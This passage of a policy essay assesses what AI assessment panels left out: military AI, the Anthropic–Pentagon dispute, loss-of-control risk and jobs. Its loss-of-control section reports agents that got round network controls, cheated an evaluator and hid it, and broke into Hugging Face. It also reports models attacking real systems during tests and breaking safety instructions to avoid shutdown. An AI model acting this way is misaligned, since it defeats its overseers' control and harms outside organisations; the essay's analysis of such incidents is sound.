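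Salvaggio compares four official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy, so the definition referred both to the people who set the goals and to those who designed the machine. The OECD removed both phrases in 2023. The EU restored "designed to operate" in the AI Act. The UN panel removed it again in July 2026, along with any mention of objectives, and defined AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that policies based on such a definition will also overlook the people who design AI and set its goals, and that officials will ask what the machine can do when they should ask who made it that way.

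Salvaggio is right about the wording. The panel's definition doesn't mention people, and "learn from experience" makes software sound more like a child than a product. But the rest of the report does discuss the builders. Salvaggio quotes its statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". The panel also called for legal incentives to make companies develop safer systems, and devoted a section to the concentration of the AI market among a few companies.

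The AI Act is a useful check on his prediction about policy. Its definition of AI also leaves out who sets a system's objectives, but most of the Act consists of duties for the companies that supply AI and the organisations that use it. Lawmakers defined these suppliers and users separately. The UN panel could have done the same in a sentence, which would have made its report clearer.

There is also a technical reason to drop "human-defined objectives". Developers do not specify every objective a modern system ends up pursuing, and some of its behaviour surprises them. A definition that attributes every objective to people would describe such systems inaccurately, and might help a company argue that the rules do not cover behaviour it never intended. Leaving out "designed" is harder to defend, because people design every AI system, however it behaves later.

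Salvaggio's explanation for the omission is the weakest part of his case. He traces it to Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, whose warnings about human extinction present AI as something that acts in ways its designers did not expect. Salvaggio thinks such warnings help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are. But the OECD had removed the same phrases three years earlier, before the UN panel existed.

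His theory also conflicts with the critics' account of the EU group. If talk of extinction is free advertising, the companies in that group lost some of it when their colleagues cut the section on long-term risks. Yet Metzinger complained about that cut alongside industry's influence over the guidelines. If critics can say that industry gains whether a panel discusses superintelligence or leaves it out, industry's interests cannot explain either choice. The complaint about red lines is stronger because Pachl named the person she held responsible and the words that person wanted removed.

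## Whether other bodies took up military AI, and whether it mattered

Leaving military AI out of the civilian reports would have done little harm if another body had assessed it. Bengio's team wrote in 2025 that "other fora" covered the subject. Those forums have produced agreed principles, UN resolutions and a large collection of governments' opinions, but none has set up a regular scientific assessment like the civilian ones.

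### What the forums produced

The oldest forum is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which has led the Geneva talks since 2017. Its members speak for governments and decide by consensus. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, they have agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people must stay responsible for using them. Many states want to ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest, but they disagree about which weapons belong in which category.

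The group met for ten days in 2025 and spent much of that time on definitions. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a broader definition might include guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Delegates also disagreed about whether the law requires human control or human control is just a good way to comply with it. These questions are important for a treaty, but delegates could debate them without data on how often a weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier. The group's task was to draft elements of an agreement, and it had no instruction to collect such data.

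JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the treaty's member states failed to agree to negotiate binding rules, mainly because the United States and Russia objected. They gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". It was one in a narrow sense, because the group's previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument. But a few objectors had blocked negotiations on binding rules, even though Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

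The UN General Assembly first took up the rest of military AI much later, in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It adopted its first resolution on the subject, 79/239, on 24 December, nearly three weeks after Bengio's team had stopped writing. Smaller groups of states had already discussed military AI outside the UN.

In the resolution, states asked the secretary-general to summarise their views and catalogue proposals for new rules. He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier had drawn replies from 73 states, and Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less developed positions on military AI as a whole. The secretary-general's report of June 2025, A/80/78, records the hope that AI will make targeting more accurate and the worry that it will leave people less time to decide. It does not weigh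 either view, because states had asked only for a summary.

The secretary-general's report summarised governments' views and added his own conclusions. He urged nuclear-armed states to agree that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons, and he recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. States responded in December 2025 by adopting resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia were among those voting against. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where governments could share their views on the report.

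Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in 2023, asked an independent commission for a report with short- and long-term recommendations. The commission published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. It is the forums' closest equivalent to a civilian assessment report, because independent experts wrote it and it covers military AI in general. But the summit asked for a single report of strategic guidance, and the commission has no standing duty to update it.

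The newest effort comes from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which set up a permanent centre on AI, peace and security in summer 2026. In October it announced a forum on military AI to bring together governments, companies and researchers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre is also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies and looking at how armed groups misuse AI. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

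UNIDIR is still the best candidate to do the assessment of military AI that the expert reports left out. It is a research institute with a permanent centre, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all helped to pay for it. Their funding suggests that they will tolerate some outside study of military AI, but each could also cut its funding in response to findings it dislikes.

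SIPRI's yearbook is the closest thing that exists to a standing independent report. It has covered autonomous weapons in almost every edition since 2014, but these chapters mainly cover diplomacy and don't address how well the weapons work.

### Two resolutions and one model

Bruun and colleagues describe "a clear separation" between military and civilian AI within the UN. Resolution 79/239 "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", and eight months later states limited the new scientific panel to non-military AI. On paper, the two cover both domains, but states only hold meetings on military AI, with no equivalent of the civilian panel's forty scientists and annual report.

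This matters most for a model that both civilians and soldiers use, such as Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude as a "general-purpose LLM" (a large language model, the technology behind chatbots). The Pentagon uses a version called Claude Gov. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which scores the risk of each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

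A general should therefore be able to learn a good deal about Claude Gov from civilian research on Claude's abilities and typical mistakes, but may learn less from research on its safeguards. No panel is responsible for working out which findings apply to the military version. The UN panel is not allowed to discuss that version, and the diplomats in Geneva have no scientists' report to consult.

Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude for use, it and its cloud suppliers run their own evaluations, which Anthropic does not supervise. They compare the model's answers to realistic prompts with those of people and earlier models. The tests may be excellent, but the Pentagon runs them for its own purposes, and other countries' armed forces have no obvious way to learn the results.

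The EU has begun to address military AI through other policies, although its AI Act excludes military uses. The European Defence Fund makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of funding, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026). In October 2025 the European Commission also made defence one of eleven priority sectors in its strategy for increasing AI use.

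### Project Maven and the 2016 study

The first AI100 report came out in September 2016. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video. Its software labelled vehicles, people and buildings in footage that analysts had too little time to watch. Google supplied some of the technology.

The contract became public in March 2018. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that people would review what the software flagged and that the work was not for offensive use. In June it told staff it would not renew the contract, then published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

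Military AI easily meets the first condition for a decisive omission. Maven brought machine learning into American intelligence work, and the protest led one of the world's largest technology companies to give up a contract and write a policy.

It also meets the second. In 2014 Horvitz had put AI for finding targets on the study's original list of topics. In July 2015 well over a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning of an arms race in autonomous weapons. The panel could not have predicted this particular contract, but drones already produced far more video than people could watch, and software had recently become good at recognising objects in pictures.

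The third condition is harder. A study of life in North American cities would not have changed the Pentagon's plans. Its possible effect on Google is less clear, because the panel wrote for industry and AI researchers, who were on both sides of the protest. If the report had discussed what a company should decide before working for an army, Google might have written its principles before signing the contract.

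The omission of military AI from Stanford's 2016 report looks regrettable, but a chapter on it probably wouldn't have made a difference. The *New York Times* reported in May 2018 that people at Google had worried about bad publicity from the contract well before it became public, so the company already had warning that the work would be controversial. The employees organised without a chapter from Stanford.

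### General-purpose models in the armed forces

The 2025 safety report differs because it treated military AI as narrow AI, although armed forces were already using general-purpose models too.

In 2024 the Pentagon "began using Claude in connection with various military operations", according to a court order that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The California judge also dates use by US defence and intelligence agencies to 2024. The premise was therefore incomplete before the writing stopped in December 2024.

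The writers could have known part of this. In November 2024 Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use its open-weight Llama models. The same week, Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that they would supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Neither announcement disclosed much about what the models would do, but together they showed that military AI was no longer limited to narrow systems.

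The evidence grew quickly after that:

- From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.
- In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.
- Media reports that Anthropic put before a court linked its technology to the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

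The US military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran, with people making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could also describe narrow systems, so this is weak evidence about the use of general-purpose models.

None of this shows a general-purpose model choosing a target and firing at it. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare throughout, and a defender of the report could fairly say that the weapons still ran on narrow AI. But most military work does not involve firing weapons, and general-purpose models also do intelligence analysis and hacking for civilians.

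### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The dates below come mainly from the California court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

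| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth orders that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with it |
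| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic challenges the decisions in two courts |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation before it: the military's own |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on a parallel designation |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation before it, by two votes to one |
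| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic's argument about weapons was largely technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the military runs operations. The company did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing laws.

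Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened Anthropic with two penalties that are hard to reconcile: declaring the company a security risk and excluding it, or declaring it essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. The evidence in California did not support this. Anthropic cannot open, alter or switch off a copy of a model after delivering it, and the copy does not change by itself. The government backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

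The judge also noticed that Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here". The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The appeals court reached the opposite result under a different law, from 2018. That law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whereas the law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The majority held that the person's motives don't matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch. The judges answered that the company still shapes each new version of its model through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

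*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also left the final judgement about such risks to the president and the defence secretary. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. Bot Mutiny quotes her view that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on how customers use its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

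The next day, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, which was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

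### What a chapter on military use might have changed

The dispute leaves little doubt that military use of general-purpose AI drove major decisions. A president banned a leading AI company from the whole federal government, and two courts disagreed about how far such bans may go. The subject was foreseeable in December 2024, because the companies had announced that they were supplying the armed forces. The writers could hardly have predicted this particular quarrel, but they could have foreseen that when a company with strict terms of use sells to an army, somebody has to decide whose rules apply.

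It is much harder to show that a chapter in the 2025 report would have changed what readers did. It would almost certainly not have changed the Pentagon's behaviour. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 has a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and a lack of published analysis was not why he rejected Anthropic's limits.

The judges had to deal with technical questions. At the hearing in May, one of them called Claude "unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An independent account of how far those descriptions fit every large model, and of what a supplier can do to a model after delivery, would have been useful to the judges, because both courts had to rely heavily on what the two parties told them. But better technical evidence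 would probably not have changed the appeals court's ruling, because the court accepted that a supplier acting openly and with good intentions could still be a risk, and it deferred to the government on how to weigh that risk.

Other governments would have been the readers most likely to use such a chapter. Only 31 states sent the UN their views on military AI in 2025, which suggests that many had not worked out a position. A small country's defence ministry has few people who can test a language model. Before buying one, the ministry needs to know how the model fails, whether the supplier can withdraw it, and what the terms of use prohibit. The International AI Safety Report goes to governments, so a few pages in it would have reached these readers.

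No ministry has said that it bought the wrong system because those pages were missing, so the third condition remains plausible but unproven. The 2025 omission is still more likely to have been decisive than the 2016 one, because readers in 2025 had more power to act and fewer other places to look.

The UN panel had the least freedom to discuss military AI, because its mandate prevented it from doing so. It also had the clearest warning that the subject mattered, since the Anthropic dispute had been in the news for five months when the panel published its report in July 2026. It is too early to say how the omission hurt its readers.

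### The reply about classified evidence

Defenders of all three panels can reply that the evidence that matters is secret, and the court record supports them. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the department uses Claude. If the company that built the model does not know, a panel of academics without security clearances could not have known either. Much of the detail about Claude Gov became public only because Anthropic sued, more than a year after the 2025 report appeared. Any chapter judging how well Claude performed in military operations would have been guesswork.

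The reply works less well for other parts of the subject. Anthropic based its refusal on its own training and testing of Claude, not on secret operations, and outside researchers can run similar tests on commercial models. They can measure how often a model misreads a photograph, invents a source or changes its answer when someone rewords the question, all of which an intelligence analyst would want to know. Outside testing was also possible in 2016, when researchers routinely published the error rates of image-recognition software, the kind Maven would soon apply to drone video.

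The 2025 report already had a section on the reliability of general-purpose AI. That section could have included a page on what the failures it described would mean for an intelligence analyst or a targeting officer.

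## Whether the risks once set aside as speculative came to matter

The experts who played down loss of control in 2009, 2016 and 2019 thought officials did not need to worry about it yet. By the end of 2026 many officials were worried about it. The subject had become important to policy, but governments can worry about things that never happen. Although no catastrophe has occurred, AI systems got past their developers' controls and into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026.

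### From Bletchley to the UN's warning

Policy changed quickly in 2023. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Discussion soon reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public debate handles large risks. At the Bletchley summit that November, three of the four sessions on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The 28 countries attending signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

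The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble mentions control problems and models that copy themselves or train other models. Five years earlier, the EU's expert group had cut self-improving AI from its guidelines.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It described two routes to such outcomes. Novices might use AI to do serious damage, for instance with biotechnology or cyberattacks. People might also lose control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The panel reported that AI systems in laboratories had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that existing oversight cannot reliably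 detect a model that hides its abilities.

Yoshua Bengio put the warning more carefully when the report came out, saying in a statement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This claim is more modest than it sounds, because scientists can guarantee very little about any new technology. UN secretary-general António Guterres was blunter at the launch, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" and telling governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). Under its mandate, the panel could not give that advice itself.

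Researchers' plans changed too. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities for AI safety, has a separate section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

### The 2026 break-ins

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about a real incident. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the brief's summary, no person directed the individual steps.

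About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The damage seems to have been limited. An automated summary in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), records a security breach but no theft of customer data. OpenAI published two technical reports in late August, and Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) called them the big news of the week. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently, so the UN panel did not have to rely only on the companies.

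Other developers had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

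One possible excuse is that the models treated the tests as a game. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, checked this after a separate incident in July, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

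Most of these incidents happened in hacking tests, so they are poor evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is more relevant, because it describes unintended actions during the company's everyday use as well as its evaluations. The actions took place on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

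Whether any of this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for a time and then stopped them. The AAAI panel of 2009 doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts that. But the incidents do count against the idea that loss of control was too remote to study. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is able to act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system,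 not a laboratory".

The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when it might happen, but it warned against treating that uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable.

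### Misaligned models or careless companies

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had blamed the wrong party, because the system did what its developers had built it to do. They write that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. Virginia Dignum is the ethicist who reportedly threatened to leave the EU group in 2019 unless it dropped its section on long-term risks.

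Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The panel said it used words such as "seek" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but then wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. They are right that this wording goes beyond describing behaviour. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence about what it will do next, but much weaker evidence of a motive like self-sacrifice.

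Their main claim is less convincing. OpenAI had built barriers to contain the agents, and the agents got around them, so "exactly what it was built to do" is true only in a narrow sense. The two explanations are also compatible, because the company chose both the training and the security. The panel itself had said that people overlooked basic precautions.

The disagreement matters more for remedies. Tucker and colleagues think legal liability already gives governments enough reason to act, without a contested story about catastrophe. The panel discussed liability too, but noted that it can be hard to prove what caused a loss or what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover. If an agent steals customers' data, a court can probably deal with those problems. Liability helps much less with the largest risks, because a bankrupt company cannot pay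 for a disaster. Liability could still make companies more careful beforehand, especially if insurers insisted on such care.

The brief says that some experts find extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its likelihood. Tucker and colleagues call this a "presumed neutral position" that serves to justify concern. But a panel whose experts disagree has few other honest ways to describe the risk, and the brief's sentence gives both views equal space.

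### The warning against "apocalyptic" talk

On the day the brief came out, several members of the UN panel criticised how other people talk about AI risk, according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). AFP had asked them about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa complained that people treat the risk as either the end of everything or nothing much.

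The remarks do not show a split between Barral and Bengio. All three panelists were talking about outsiders, and Bengio largely agreed with the other two. He distinguished what scientists know from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree, and said the trouble with shouting is that someone else can shout too. Barral works for a company that sells AI and has an interest in a calm public, but Bengio has warned about loss of control for years.

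In 2009, the AAAI panel had also wanted a calmer debate, and proposed telling the public that experts were comfortable. Bengio asked for a discussion that included the uncertainty and "the severity of the risks", which is a better policy because it does not depend on the experts being right.

### Self-improvement and biological weapons

An intelligence explosion, which the 2009 panel doubted, has become easier to imagine. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code. In one set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel considers these results a lower bound because models have improved since the tests. Some forecasters expect progress to speed up as AI helps build better AI, and the panel thinks this would make loss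 of control more likely. But people still direct the research, so machines are not yet designing ever more intelligent machines by themselves.

There is less evidence on biological weapons, and it is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, and the difference was not significant.

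This result is good evidence against the claim that a chatbot could already turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. But so few people succeeded in either group that a trial of this size could detect only a large benefit. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who might use the same help better, and by December 2026 the models it used were more than a year old.

The UN panel's finding sounds more worrying. The panel cites studies showing that AI is progressively lowering the expertise people need to develop and use bioengineered agents, but it adds that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". The trial is consistent with that uncertainty, since a model may give novices the knowledge they lack but not the practical skill. Neither source shows that the danger is large or that it has gone away.

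### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics would object to the new attention even if catastrophe were possible, because they think it comes at the expense of people AI is harming now. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and that work on present problems would help prevent it anyway. In 2016 the White House council had made a similar argument about overlapping policies.

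The present harms are better documented than loss of control. The UN panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse material online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The panel has no comparable count of victims for loss of control.

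The main test of whether existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms looked at public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

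People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but they did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people in the third experiment, and the effect disappeared.

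Other evidence points in the same direction:

- *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage in 27 countries, found that existential risks took up a small share of reporting, well behind social and legal ones. They did get more coverage than environmental risks.
- President Joe Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, days before Bletchley, and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models.
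- Ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms on the day the summit opened.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, concludes that there is largely no support for the claim that attention to one kind of risk distracts from others, and that it may even increase attention to them.

None of this measures what happens inside an institution. Someone answering a survey can worry about many risks at once, but an official has limited meetings and a panel has limited pages. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise or what regulators attend to.

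The assessment reports provide some of the best evidence that attention to speculative risks can crowd out other topics. When Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 safety report, it kept loss of control and dropped topics such as bias and privacy. That was a clear case of crowding out, even if the team expected other bodies to cover those topics. The UN panel's choice of first brief is a weaker example. In July the panel named the environment and child safety among its planned subjects, but the brief it published in September was on agents. Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel chose to study this incident over others. It probably did so because the incident was new and important, and because world leaders were about to meet in New York. The other briefs may come later, but a child-safety official waiting for one has some reason to feel crowded out.

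The critics are therefore probably wrong about the public but partly right about panels. Leaving out catastrophic risk would not solve the panels' problem, because any large topic takes up pages that other topics could use. A panel can limit the damage by checking that someone else covers the topics it has dropped and telling readers who does.

### What an earlier reader could have done

Loss of control clearly meets the first condition for a decisive omission, because concern about it helped bring about a summit, an international report and part of an EU law.

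These risks were also foreseeable. When Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, a figure that Hoes and Gilardi describe as frequently cited. The AI100 panel could not have read the results before it published that September, but it could have asked colleagues the same question. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues in June 2016, had explained reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing its task. The paper used a cleaning robot as its example, so a panel could have covered the problem without mentioning superintelligence. The UN panel's brief on agents discusses the same behaviour. The EU group's own draft included a version of these risks.

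It is harder to say what readers would have done differently. In 2009 they could have done very little, because nobody had a general-purpose agent to test. By 2016 a research funder could have paid for work on controlling AI systems. The AI100 panel wrote partly for funders, and a page presenting control as an unsolved technical problem might have brought money and students into the field sooner. In 2026 the UN panel reported that reliable methods were still lacking. But a funder who wanted that advice could find it elsewhere, since the White House council recommended long-term research a month after the AI100 report.

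In 2019 the most important reader was the European Commission, which was about to draft the AI Act. Its proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add rules for those models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared. The section that the EU group deleted would have given someone drafting a law little to work with beyond its call for more research. It did not warn about systems with many uses and hard-to-specify goals, and an early warning of that kind might have saved lawmakers some trouble.

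The guidelines that survived also covered part of what went wrong at OpenAI, since they included protecting systems against attack and providing a way to stop them safely. This partly supports the White House council's view that ordinary safety work prepares people for larger risks. But the UN panel doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, and standard security checklists do not usually cover intrusions by the product itself.

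So the omissions of 2016 and 2019 meet the first two conditions, but the third only weakly. The AI100 panel's statement that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind has held up for ten years. But the panel would have done better to leave out its claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible, because it gave funders a reason not to support research on controlling them.

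## Whether panels neglected the effects on jobs

Nearly all the main assessment reports discuss employment. The clearest exception is a 2025 report for the governor of California, which openly left the subject out. The reports therefore give little support to critics who think experts neglect present harms, including lost jobs, when they write about catastrophe.

### Which reports covered labour

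The standing committee of AI100 discussed jobs while framing the 2016 study, and the panel made "employment and workplace" one of its eight domains. The panel included Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist who studies how digital technology affects work. The 2021 panel returned to the subject under a standing question about AI's socioeconomic effects. The EU group's checklist for developers included one item on whether a system might cause job losses or de-skill workers.

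Both editions of the International AI Safety Report have a chapter on labour markets. It is slightly surprising that the 2026 edition kept the chapter while cutting other material, since people who study frontier models don't usually specialise in jobs. It was probably kept because forecasts about jobs depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. Bengio and colleagues write that many disagreements among economists come from different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the economy one of its seven domains, although it treats the effect on the labour market as an evidence gap.

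Reports with a technical remit are more likely to leave out labour. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), is limited to technical research, "excluding AI policy research", which rules out advice on retraining or unemployment benefits. But it does include labour in a list of real-world impacts that researchers should measure, along with deepfakes, inequality and mental health.

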